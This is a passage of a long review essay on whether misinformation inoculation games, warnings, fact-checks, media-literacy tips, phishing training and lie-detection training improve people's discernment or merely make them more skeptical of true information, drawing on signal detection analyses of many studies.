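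Three-quarters of the tweets were false, and Graham and colleagues accept that this may have given people good reason to be suspicious. They kept the imbalance because they worried that cutting the share of false tweets might weaken the inoculation. But the imbalance alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because Tetris players saw the same mix and became only slightly more skeptical the second time, while *Bad News* players became much more skeptical.

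The students also asked whether tweets were true or accurate, whereas Basol and colleagues had asked whether they were reliable. This difference probably didn't matter much, because an earlier study found that people gave similar ratings whether researchers asked if a headline was "accurate", "reliable" or "trustworthy".

### The Indian experiment and its rerun

The largest gain in the first table came from Iyengar and colleagues, who tested 1,002 adults from Indian universities. Participants rated two true and six fake Indian headlines, played *Bad News*, and then rated a different set of eight. Discernment rose by 0.45, with no obvious ceiling effect.

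However, everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set was easier, people would have done better on it even without playing the game. The usual solution is counterbalancing, where half of the participants get the sets in the opposite order so that any difference in difficulty cancels out.

Seabrooke and colleagues reran the experiment this way with 150 Indian nationals recruited online. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and response bias didn't change significantly either. The result was the same among the 75% of participants who could later pick out the game's trolling badge, so inattention doesn't seem to explain it.

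If easier headlines had produced the Indian gain, it should have reappeared among the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order. Instead, their discernment didn't change, and they only became somewhat more skeptical. A group of this size would normally be large enough to detect an effect of 0.45, so the order of the headlines doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. It might also have mattered that the studies recruited people in different ways, that the headlines were older by the time of the rerun, or that the game's designers update it periodically.

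The small number of headlines is probably part of the problem. With two true and six fake headlines, a participant's AUC depends on 12 comparisons between a true headline and a fake one, and each true headline appears in half of them. If one true story looks strange, many people's scores will fall sharply. The student replications, with eight true and 24 false tweets, gave 192 comparisons per person. The choice of headlines can also matter. In Roozenbeek's 2021 experiment, players became clearly more skeptical of one set of headlines, while their skepticism of the other hardly changed.

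The rerun is strong evidence against a gain as large as 0.45, but with 150 people it can't rule out a gain of about 0.1. It also had no control group, which Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

Another positive result comes from a 2024 study of 516 Swedish school students, whose average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues give the effect size as 0.06 and call it negligible, but that figure looks too low. AUC scores in their own Indian sample had a standard deviation of a little over 0.2, and with that much variation, a rise of 0.04 would be an effect of nearly 0.2, which is small but worth having if it's real. The Swedish study had no control group, so the students might have improved for other reasons.

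### Reviews that reach opposite conclusions

Reviewers have tried to settle the question by combining many experiments, and they disagree too.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 people, covering inoculation of every kind, from infographics to games. On average, inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations, raised belief in true information by 0.20 and improved discernment between the two by 0.20. If this is right, inoculation does not make people more doubtful of information in general.

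The results for games and videos were less impressive. Lu and colleagues grouped them as "active" inoculation, which reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 and left belief in true information about the same (−0.03). The overall rise in trust came from graphics and courses, and it was largest in studies about climate change. Unlike a game about trolling, a graphic about the scientific consensus gives people a reason to believe a true claim. The result for games and videos would still be good news, because people would have become more suspicious of falsehoods without losing trust in the truth.

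The review has serious problems, though. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) checked it against the original studies and found that at least 11 studies did not belong in the analysis of belief in misinformation, mostly because they had measured something else. At least 11 did not belong in the analysis of belief in true information, where they made up 41% of the weight. Three studies had implausible sample sizes. Lu, Hu and colleagues clarified parts of their methods section in a *Correction* (2025).

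Unpublished studies could also change these estimates. When Lu and colleagues applied a standard correction for them, the fall in belief in misinformation shrank from 0.36 to 0.14, and the rise in belief in true information shrank from 0.20 to 0.04.

The discernment result held up under that correction. But Lu and colleagues measured discernment by subtracting average ratings, the method that can make a change in suspicion look like a change in judgement. Their reference list shows that all 12 experiments behind this result came from five papers, all co-authored by Roozenbeek and van der Linden. For other outcomes, such as belief in false information, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of van der Linden's team and those of other researchers. They couldn't make that comparison for discernment because they had no results from other researchers.

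In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to the criticism about methods by reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 people using signal detection theory, the framework the critics had recommended. They report that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, and did not make them more skeptical overall. Van der Linden is a co-author.

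Another review used the same theory and found the reverse: inoculation did not improve discernment and made people more likely to call information false, as did two other kinds of training. The review, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several kinds of training through the control groups they share.

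According to the supporting tables, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.14, and raised the criterion, c, by 0.10. If people had believed 80% of true messages and 40% of false ones, as in the earlier example, they would now believe about 77% and 36%. But when only 5% of messages are false, even this small shift would make people lose about 29 true beliefs for every 2 false beliefs they avoided.

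Financial incentives raised d′ by 0.20 in the same analysis, without making people more skeptical. So people can do better on these tests when they have a reason to try, and the method can detect the improvement.

However, the analysis provides limited evidence about inoculation. It included 30,530 people in total, but only 729 of the 19,260 in its main analysis had received inoculation alone. Some rating scales also had a neutral middle point, such as the seven-point scale that Basol and colleagues used. The researchers treated middle answers as missing and then removed participants with missing answers, losing about 28% of people overall. This could distort the results if training makes people more or less likely to choose the middle of the scale. The researchers ran a further check using only scales without a middle point, but it included nobody who had received inoculation.

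Inoculation also did less for the discernment of people aged 30 and over than for those aged 18 to 29, by more than 0.2 on the d′ scale. This is only weak evidence that age matters, because the analysis tested many such differences with few inoculated people. The Canadian students showed no gain, even though nearly all of them were 25 or younger.

Pfänder and Altay, whose earlier review found that people are already slightly too skeptical of news, have also been analyzing experiments that train people to detect misinformation. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) sets out their plan to calculate changes in d′ and c separately for each experiment and then combine them. In their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they had data from 13 experiments and called the effectiveness of such training "not (yet) clear".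 None of the 13 tested an inoculation game or video, so those data can't settle the argument about *Bad News*.

### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree less about discernment than they appear to. An analysis of 37,025 people can detect a tiny improvement that a study of 150 or 353 people would miss, and the range in the network meta-analysis is consistent with a small gain. *Bad News* could improve discernment, but too slightly for most players to notice.

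Simchon and colleagues' finding of no added skepticism is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that they compared trained people with control groups. People often become warier when they rate the same posts twice, so comparing players only before and after the game will overstate its effect. But the study of Canadian students also had a control group, and the game still made players much more skeptical. An average over 33 experiments could also hide a shift that happens with only some games.

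Stafford raises a different worry, that the 33 experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't help. For example, the fake items might all have obvious signs that real misinformation lacks, and people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. Stafford doesn't know of any such flaw, and the analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he argues that 33 similar experiments shouldn't count 33 times as much as one contrary result from elsewhere, and he points to an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues that found more skepticism and no better discernment.

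The critics overlap too, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham wrote the first reanalysis and took part in the Indian rerun. This makes the Canadian replications especially valuable, because they came from another university. They also used more true tweets than Basol and colleagues did and included a control group.

The tests could make the game look more effective than it is. In the Indian experiment, researchers chose two fake headlines to represent each of three techniques taught in the game (impersonation, conspiracy and discrediting). Someone who has just learned these techniques should do well on that test. Outside the experiment, many false stories use none of the game's six techniques, and some true stories use several. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarized coverage in reputable newspapers, so a player who treats polarization as a sign of fake news will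 sometimes reject good reporting.

How to interpret the ratings also depends on what the researchers ask. Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Families left shivering as heartless landlord ignores broken boiler", and the story is true. Someone who has watched the video on emotional language can correctly say both that the headline plays on readers' feelings and that the boiler is broken. If researchers ask only how manipulative the headline is, a higher rating might show learning, but if they ask whether the story is true, a lower rating is a mistake. Studies of the games have used both kinds of question, so a review that pools them may be mixing two different skills.

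Seabrooke and colleagues suggest other reasons why *Bad News* might fail to improve discernment. The game focuses on misinformation and teaches little about how to recognise true news, although discernment requires both. It also teaches explicit rules, while people seem to judge headlines mostly by intuition. In one study, participants said they were guessing or using intuition for most headlines, yet they did better than chance. A list of six techniques may not add much to this intuition. Leder and colleagues have tried adding practice with feedback after the game.

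So far, the evidence that *Bad News* makes players more skeptical is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more discerning. The evidence on videos is more favourable, but it comes largely from the people who developed this kind of training. An independent test with a control group and plenty of true items, including some emotional ones, would help resolve the question more than another review of the same experiments.

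### What people share

Training might also change what people share. In the review by Lu and colleagues, games and videos lowered people's willingness to share misinformation by 0.09 and left their willingness to share true information about the same (0.06). Inoculation of all kinds improved sharing discernment, the gap between the two, by 0.18. But the 0.18 figure comes from eight experiments in just two papers, both by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and co-authors.

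*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Its two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Neither measures whether trained people have also stopped sharing true content.

These results describe what people say they would share. Someone who has just finished a lesson on misinformation may answer a survey carefully and still forward a rumour to her family that evening. If the lesson has made her tired of checking everything, she may also start to skip the news altogether, and a study in which everyone rates the same headlines would not detect that.

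## General warnings, fact-checks and media-literacy tips

Games such as *Bad News* show players what manipulation looks like, but a general warning only tells people that some of what they read is false. Someone who believes the warning learns that falsehoods are more common than she thought, so it makes sense for her to raise her criterion for believing things and accept fewer items, both true and false.

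According to *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (2022), people in conversation normally assume that others are telling the truth. When experiments made them suspicious of a sender, they became better at spotting false messages but worse at recognising true ones.

Fact-checks avoid the problem by giving information about one claim. Some media-literacy tips, such as looking up who runs a website, can help a reader separate good sources from bad ones. Others, such as being skeptical of headlines, work more like a general warning.

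### Warnings and fact-check labels

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared a general warning with labels on individual headlines, using a May 2017 experiment with 2,994 people in the United States. Some participants first read a warning about misleading articles, with advice on spotting them, similar to one Facebook had just shown its users. Everyone except a separate control group then rated nine political headlines, six false and three true, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). For some people, four of the false headlines carried a label saying that the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact had disputed them or rated them false.

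The warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and belief in true headlines by 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It made people slightly more doubtful of both, with no sign that it helped them tell true from false.

The labels did much better. The share of people who thought a false headline was accurate fell from 29% without a label to 19% with a "Disputed" label and 16% with a "Rated false" label. Neither label measurably changed belief in the true headlines.

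The warning also did less damage when people saw it with labels. Among people who saw "Rated false" labels, the warning left belief in true headlines about the same (+0.02), perhaps because they could see which headlines to doubt. But Clayton and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and the result is based on only three true headlines.

Fact-checkers can't check every story, and readers may assume that a false story without a label has passed a check. Clayton and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but note that their experiment couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one an earlier study reported.

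### Three countries and six kinds of message

The broadest test of these methods covered fact-checks, tips and news stories about misinformation. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran survey experiments with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong, or 6,127 in total. They suspected that the usual messages breed doubt because they blame people or exaggerate the threat, so they wrote a new version of each:

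- **Fact-checks** usually name the politician or outlet behind a false claim. The new version concentrated on the claim itself.
- **Tips** usually explain how to spot fake news. The new version explained how to spot bias.
- **News coverage** usually describes misinformation without saying how common it is. The new version added that it isn't widespread.

Participants saw two posts of one kind on a mock Facebook page, except for the control group, which saw none of these messages. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two invented claims on a scale of 1 to 4, and said how much they trusted seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government.

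The table gives the change in belief compared with the control group, in points on the four-point scale. A dash means the change wasn't statistically significant.

| Message | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, usual | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, new | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips, usual | −0.14 | – | – | – |
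| Tips, new | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage, usual | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News coverage, new | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, none of the messages had a significant effect on either kind of claim, although the results pointed in similar directions. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong participants, who were younger, may already have known more about misinformation.

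According to the paper's abstract, all the interventions reduced belief in both false information and facts. The results for each country are less uniform. In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in false claims. The usual tips on spotting fake news, which people often blame for cynicism, had no significant effect on belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland, though the study could have missed a small decrease.

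The new versions did no better overall. The tips on spotting bias did worst, since they lowered belief in true claims in both countries without clearly lowering belief in false ones. The new fact-check seemed to avoid reducing belief in true claims in the United States, but in Poland the usual fact-check did so instead. This looks more like chance than a real advantage for either, and direct comparisons between the new and usual versions found almost no significant differences. The changes may have been too subtle, because more than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had noticed them. But the results were similar among those who passed.

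Hoes and colleagues also calculated discernment by subtracting average ratings. Both fact-checks improved discernment in the United States, and the usual news coverage made it worse in Poland. The other messages had no clear effect in those two countries.

Whether the new kind of news coverage does more good than harm also depends on how common false claims are. In the United States, it lowered belief in false claims about twice as much as belief in true ones. But if only 5% of the claims people saw were false, and every lost point of belief mattered equally, the coverage would do about nine times as much harm as good.

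However, most of the messages didn't affect trust in institutions. People became more doubtful of particular statements without deciding that journalists or scientists were less trustworthy in general.

The paper gives an average rating of 1.26 for false claims in Poland, with a standard deviation of 1.11. That combination is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4. It may only be a misprint, but it makes the size of the Polish effects less certain.

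### Facebook's tips

In April 2017, Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries. The tips are simple rules, such as to be skeptical of headlines whose shocking claims sound unbelievable. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips on 4,907 Americans after the 2018 midterm elections and on two groups in India around the 2019 general election.

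Guess and colleagues found that the tips widened the gap between belief in mainstream and false news by 26.5% in the United States and by about 17% in an online sample of mostly well-educated Indians. Belief in mainstream news fell in both groups, but by less than belief in false news.

Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024), in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, tested the same tips on headlines about cancer. They also tested a shortened version of BOAST, a cancer charity's tips that warn readers about health stories that are biased, overblown, written by amateurs, meant to sell something, taken out of context or too early to be useful. Half of their 1,200 American participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half said whether they would share them.

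The next table compares people who saw no tips with people who did. The last column shows d′, calculated from each group's percentages. These values are rough, because a proper calculation would use each person's answers.

| Tips and headlines | True or mainstream headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook tips, US political news | 57% → 55% | 32% → 24% | 0.64 → 0.83 |
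| Facebook tips, Indian news (online sample) | 63% → 60% | 49% → 44% | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Facebook tips, US cancer news | 57% → 57% | 28% → 23% | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| BOAST tips, US cancer news | 57% → 49% | 28% → 23% | 0.76 → 0.71 |

(In one sentence, Guess and colleagues describe the American 57% and 55% as the share who disbelieved mainstream news, but their other results show that belief fell.)

In the American study of political news, d′ rises clearly, so the gap didn't widen only because people became warier. In India d′ barely rises, and the 17% improvement there sounds impressive partly because people in the control group could hardly tell the two kinds of news apart.

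Guess and colleagues also tested the tips in face-to-face interviews with 3,744 people in a largely rural part of northern India and found no significant effect on belief in either kind of news. Only 11% of these people used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online sample, so many of them had little experience of judging news online. Even in the online sample, only 28% correctly answered all the questions about what the tips said, compared with 66% of the Americans.

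The cancer results show how much the wording of tips can matter. Both the Facebook tips and BOAST cut belief in inaccurate headlines to 23%, although the drop for the Facebook tips narrowly missed statistical significance. BOAST also cut belief in accurate headlines by 8 points, while the Facebook tips left it unchanged.

Lyons and colleagues suspect that the advice about research that is "too early to be useful" led people to reject accurate headlines. Many of the accurate headlines described promising early studies, such as "Blood-test biopsy could speed up cancer treatment". A reader who has learned to be wary of early research may mark this headline as inaccurate, even though it correctly reports what the researchers found. The advice helps a patient decide whether to ask for a new test, but not whether a report is true.

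Lyons and colleagues tested only the short tips. The full BOAST programme also includes examples and feedback, which might teach people when to apply each rule.

The results for sharing were different. The Facebook tips lowered the percentage of people willing to share an inaccurate cancer headline from 23% to 14%, but also lowered the percentage willing to share an accurate one from 28% to 24%. BOAST didn't significantly improve people's choices about what to share.

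### Tips for recognising reliable news

Tips can also explain what to trust. *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust* (Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, 2024) tested three sets of tips on 3,919 Americans. One encouraged skepticism of false news, another encouraged trust in true news, and the third did both.

All three sets of tips improved discernment, both in what people believed and in what they would share. The trust tips worked mainly by making people accept and share more true news. They also raised trust in traditional media, whereas most of the messages Hoes and colleagues tested left trust in institutions unchanged.

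Altay and colleagues also varied the share of true news. The skepticism tips and the trust tips each worked best when half the news was true. The mixed tips worked best when 75% was true, the most realistic proportion in the experiment. So a test with too many false items could favour the wrong tips.

Tips that build trust could instead make people believe too much. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because discernment improved. But trusting traditional media more is only a good idea where those media are reliable. The same advice could mislead people in a country where the government controls the main newspapers and television channels.

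### Checking a source by leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it and looking up what other sources say about it. Researchers call this lateral reading. It can confirm honest messages as well as expose dishonest ones, so in theory learning it needn't make people more doubtful overall.

Getting people to use these methods is harder. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (2021), 230 students in a civics course rated how often they used them, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). Among students who had lessons in lateral reading, the average for finding out who publishes a website rose from 3.01 to 3.53, compared with a rise from 2.76 to 2.97 in the comparison classes. But the lessons made almost no difference to how often students said they checked information against another source. Students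 may also overstate how often they do what their teacher has just recommended.

In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) looked for longer-lasting effects in 459 students at one Swedish school. Some classes spent about half an hour on a lateral-reading workshop called *News Evaluator*, others played *Bad News*, and a third group did neither. Teachers led a discussion after each activity. Earlier research had found a fairly large benefit from the workshop within days (d = 0.65), but these students took their final test about three months later.

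By then, neither activity had a significant effect. Only 13% of the workshop students used Google, reverse image search or a similar tool during the final test, compared with 12% before the workshop. The figures for the control group were 15% and 14%. Lessons on misinformation in five school subjects, including history, psychology and art, had no significant lasting effect either.

There was one hint of a benefit when students rated a true Facebook post from 1 to 7 for reliability. Most were suspicious of it, but the workshop students' average rating rose from 2.43 to 2.94, while the control group's rose only from 2.54 to 2.58. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), though lateral reading should increase trust in true posts like this one.

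The study can't rule out small effects. It had only 79 students in the control group, used just two posts to test lateral reading, and couldn't fully randomise how classes were assigned. Nygren and Efimova also cite research suggesting that lateral reading can mislead people who know little about a subject, because their searches may take them to more low-quality sources.

Evidence from other programmes is limited too. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review of school programmes that teach adolescents to judge health claims. The review generally found short-term gains in knowledge and skills. A separate review of health-literacy programmes in the community started with 1,117 articles, but only seven studies met its standards.

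### Does media literacy make people cynical?

Some tips and warnings make people doubt true information, but this loss of trust had faded in the studies that checked again later. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again after a week, all the effects had disappeared, including the benefits. In the American study by Guess and colleagues, the drop in belief in mainstream news was no longer measurable after about three weeks. Some of the benefit remained, since 29% of people who had seen the tips believed false headlines, compared with 33% of those who hadn't.

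Part of that lasting benefit may come from some participants remembering their earlier answers, since the American follow-up included headlines they had already rated. The Indian follow-up used new headlines and showed no lasting effect.

A Hungarian study, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024), found a more selective effect. Four weeks after the intervention, participants who received it rated fake political news as less accurate than the control group did (d = 0.27), with no difference for real political news. The improvement in discernment was smaller (d = 0.21) but statistically significant. However, a second analysis gave odds of about four to one against any improvement, so the evidence for it is weak.

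These studies mostly tested a single message or a short lesson. If people hear warnings about fake news every week from schools, social media companies and journalists, their doubts might not have time to fade. Testing this would require following people through years of repeated warnings.

Skepticism can also come from existing habits of thought. Nygren and Efimova found that students who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to consider evidence against their beliefs, were more doubtful of both true and false news. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that schools could teach a good habit of thought and still find that students trust accurate reporting less.

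Losing some trust in a source can be justified, because some sources deserve less trust than others. In the American study by Guess and colleagues, the tips mostly reduced belief in headlines that people already found less plausible, which came from false-news sites, highly partisan sites and mainstream outlets that few people recognised. The tips may have slightly raised belief in stories from well-known outlets. The Indian online sample didn't show this pattern, and people in it seemed to become more skeptical of everything.

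The American pattern is only partly reassuring. It makes sense to be more careful with an unfamiliar newspaper than with a well-known one, but the unfamiliar newspapers in the study were real news outlets, and readers treated them a little more like fake ones.

Whether the tips do more good than harm therefore depends on what people read. Suppose someone reads 1,000 stories, of which 5% are false, and the tips change her beliefs by the average amounts in the American study. She would avoid about 4 false beliefs but lose about 19 true ones. Guess and colleagues got a more favourable result when they used records of the news sites some of their participants had visited. Because these people got most of their news from well-known outlets, where the tips did little or no damage, the share of stories they judged correctly would rise from 62.9% to 64.6%. Someone who relies on a little-known local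 paper might not get the same benefit.

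## Scam, phishing and lie-detection training and the treatment of honest people

Wrongly doubting a headline usually does little immediate harm, but an employee who deletes a genuine email from the payroll office may not get paid. Phishing emails imitate trusted senders to steal passwords, money or data, so they often look like such messages. Training people to spot them therefore shows whether suspicion spreads to honest senders.

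### Tests with real and fake emails

In a laboratory test, people try to tell genuine emails or websites from fake ones, often both before and after training. Researchers can then count how many of the genuine items and how many of the fakes people accept.

*Anti-Phishing Phil* describes an early test of this kind, in which participants spent 15 minutes playing a game about spotting fraudulent websites, reading a tutorial based on the game, or reading training materials already available online. The game players became the best at identifying fraudulent sites. In 2010, Kumaraguru, Sheng and colleagues used signal detection theory to examine both kinds of error, trusting fraudulent sites and rejecting genuine ones. They found that the game had improved people's ability to tell the two apart, while the existing materials had mainly made them more suspicious. This may be because the game makes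 players judge genuine web addresses as well as fake ones.

The same research group developed embedded training, in which an organisation sends its staff fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks sees a short lesson straight away. In early trials of their system, PhishGuru, people still remembered the lesson after 28 days and were just as willing as before to click on links in legitimate messages.

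Casey Canfield, who studied phishing at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the university's news article *Gone phishin'* (2016) that embedded training may not always help people tell phishing emails from real ones. Canfield says it is "probably making them more cautious", and that this may be the more useful result. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) calculated that correcting people's response bias would bring a greater net benefit than improving their discernment. That may be true for an employer, which can lose a lot of money from one stolen password, but it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

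Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people perform differently when they judge an email than when they decide how to respond to it. An employee might think an email is probably genuine and still not click, because a mistake would do so much harm. A test that measures only whether people can identify phishing would miss this.

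People often misjudge genuine emails, even when they know they are being tested. In *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, participants misjudged about a quarter of the genuine emails and about a quarter of the phishing emails. The training module in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) gives nine tips for identifying phishing emails, and participants judged legitimate emails more accurately than phishing emails on most workplace topics. But comparing the two kinds of email can't show what the tips changed.

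In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, participants learned about phishing from a voice assistant or from written facts and advice, including the fact that scammers like to invoke authority. Some people in each group then marked genuine emails as phishing. One of them misapplied the lesson about authority, rejecting a real email because it came from the mayor's office, "which is used as the 'authority' hence it is phishing". This participant had spotted a real persuasion technique, but genuine emails also come from people in authority.

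### Large workplace trials

Unlike laboratory volunteers, employees often don't pay attention to their training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested embedded training on more than 19,500 staff at a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to see one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message as a control, when they clicked on a fake phishing link.

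Trained employees clicked on the fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. Which email they received made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2% of untrained employees fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% of them fell for one about vacation policy, as did 30% to 32% of each trained group. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, so many employees can't have learned much.

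Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested mandatory lessons on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Some employees watched lectures, and others also practised on sample emails. Afterwards, 10.5% of trained employees and 9.8% of untrained ones clicked on a fake phishing email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial couldn't rule out a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found.

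Training can also make people less careful. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 14,733 employees of a large company received up to eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for one. This half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security, because 43% of those who remembered it said it made them feel safe.

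*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is much more positive. It reports that within six months of regular training and simulated attacks, employees fell for phishing about half as often as they had in January, before the training began. A fall over time is harder to interpret than a difference from an untrained group, because some fake emails are much more convincing than others.

The three trials by Ho and colleagues, Rozema and Davis, and the *Phishing in Organizations* team measured how often employees clicked on fake emails but not how they treated genuine ones. Many of the fakes in the healthcare trial copied ordinary office messages about topics such as benefits enrolment and the dress code, so an employee who learned to ignore such messages would also miss the real ones.

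Companies could measure this fairly easily. They already send staff genuine emails with links, so they could compare how many trained and untrained employees click on them.

### Genuine emails that employees report as phishing

Some evidence comes from buttons that employees use to report suspicious emails to a security team. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails reported at a bank with about 60,000 staff between January 2022 and April 2023. The *Phishing in Organizations* team collected similar data from more than 21,000 employees. The table excludes the simulated phishing emails that the two employers sent.

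| What the reported email turned out to be | Bank | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 45% | 49% |
| **Unwanted, such as spam, but not directly dangerous** | 17% | 33% |
| **Malicious** | 34% | 18% |
| **Impossible to classify** | 3% | – |

Nearly half of the reported emails were harmless, but employees receive far more genuine email than phishing, so even a low error rate would produce many mistaken reports. The bank had about three harmless reports for every ten employees and the company had about one for every six, each over about 15 months. Nobody knows how many genuine emails employees deleted or ignored without reporting them.

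Training may increase mistaken reports. Doing and colleagues saw signs that bank employees reported more harmless emails around the time of training and phishing simulations. But privacy rules prevented the researchers from matching reports to each person's training, and other events at the bank could have affected the numbers.

Reporting a legitimate email by mistake does less damage than deleting it, because someone checks the email and tells the employee whether it is safe. The employee still loses some time. At the bank, pressing the report button moved the email to the deleted folder, so the employee had to retrieve it before acting on it. Doing and colleagues therefore recommend fast replies, so that employees can get back to work.

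The company limited the work of checking by having software sort the reports first. Over 15 months, administrators had to decide on only 689 of the 7,191 reports, about 1.5 a day. With a system like this, an employer can encourage staff to report anything doubtful without losing many genuine messages.

### Training people to catch liars

Face-to-face conversation is different, because people usually start from trust. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering that it might be a lie. They start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as a contradiction, an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this habit usually serves people well because most of what they hear is honest, although it also gives liars an advantage. A lesson on spotting liars could be another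 such prompt and make people suspicious of everyone.

Without training, people are poor at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to do so without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) points to research showing that liars and truth-tellers behave almost identically, and no sign always gives a liar away. Looking for the wrong signs is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people detect lies poorly, and a lesson on body language has little to teach them. It may still make them readier to accuse someone who is fidgeting because an interview makes her nervous.

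In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) used signal detection theory to study police investigators and students. Neither training nor experience improved people's ability to tell lies from truths, but both seemed to make them more likely to judge that someone was lying. The finding about experience is hard to interpret, because suspicious people may be more likely to join the police. The combined evidence on training came from only two studies, and some other researchers have found no such bias.

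Suspicion of a person can also lead investigators to believe something false. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, showed or played ten prison inmates' confessions to students and police investigators. Half of the confessions were true, and the inmates had invented the rest for the study. The students were generally more accurate, while the investigators were more confident and more inclined to judge the inmates guilty. Judging an inmate guilty meant believing the confession, so the investigators were biased towards guilt rather than towards disbelieving what they heard.

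*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016), the largest review, found more encouraging results for training. It combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. Eleven of the studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. The table shows how much better trained people did, in standard deviations, with statistically significant figures in bold.

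| What the training taught | Accuracy on lies | Accuracy on truths |
|---|---|---|
| All training | **0.42** | 0.06 |
| Signs of lying | **0.55** | −0.05 |
| Signs of telling the truth | **0.25** | **0.78** |

On average, trained people caught more lies and recognised about as many truths as before, so their discernment improved. This is better than the shift towards suspicion that Meissner and Kassin found. But the effect on recognising truths varied widely between studies. Training significantly improved it in six of the eleven studies and significantly worsened it in three, so some programmes did harm honest speakers.

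Honest speakers benefited most from programmes that taught listeners the signs of truth. These programmes concentrated on what people say, not how they behave. For example, people describing real events tend to give more details, correct themselves more often and admit more readily that they have forgotten something. When a robbery victim says, "No, wait, the car was parked on the left," or can't remember its colour, an untrained listener might become suspicious, but a trained one would know that honest witnesses often talk like this.

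However, only four of the studies that taught signs of truth reported separate results for lies and truths, and all four used this kind of lesson about content. It is unclear whether people improved because they were looking for honesty or because words are more informative than body language. Sporer and colleagues ran most of the studies that taught signs of truth and also helped write the review. These signs are only slightly more common in true accounts, and a liar who knows them can add some details and an apology for a bad memory.

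### Fraud lessons and real callers

A fraud lesson should ideally help people refuse a fake investment while still accepting a real one. Very few trials have measured both outcomes. The Kenyan phone-scam experiment by Kubilay and colleagues did, and its tips mainly made people more cautious. But participants judged messages in a survey, so the experiment didn't measure how they respond to actual calls.

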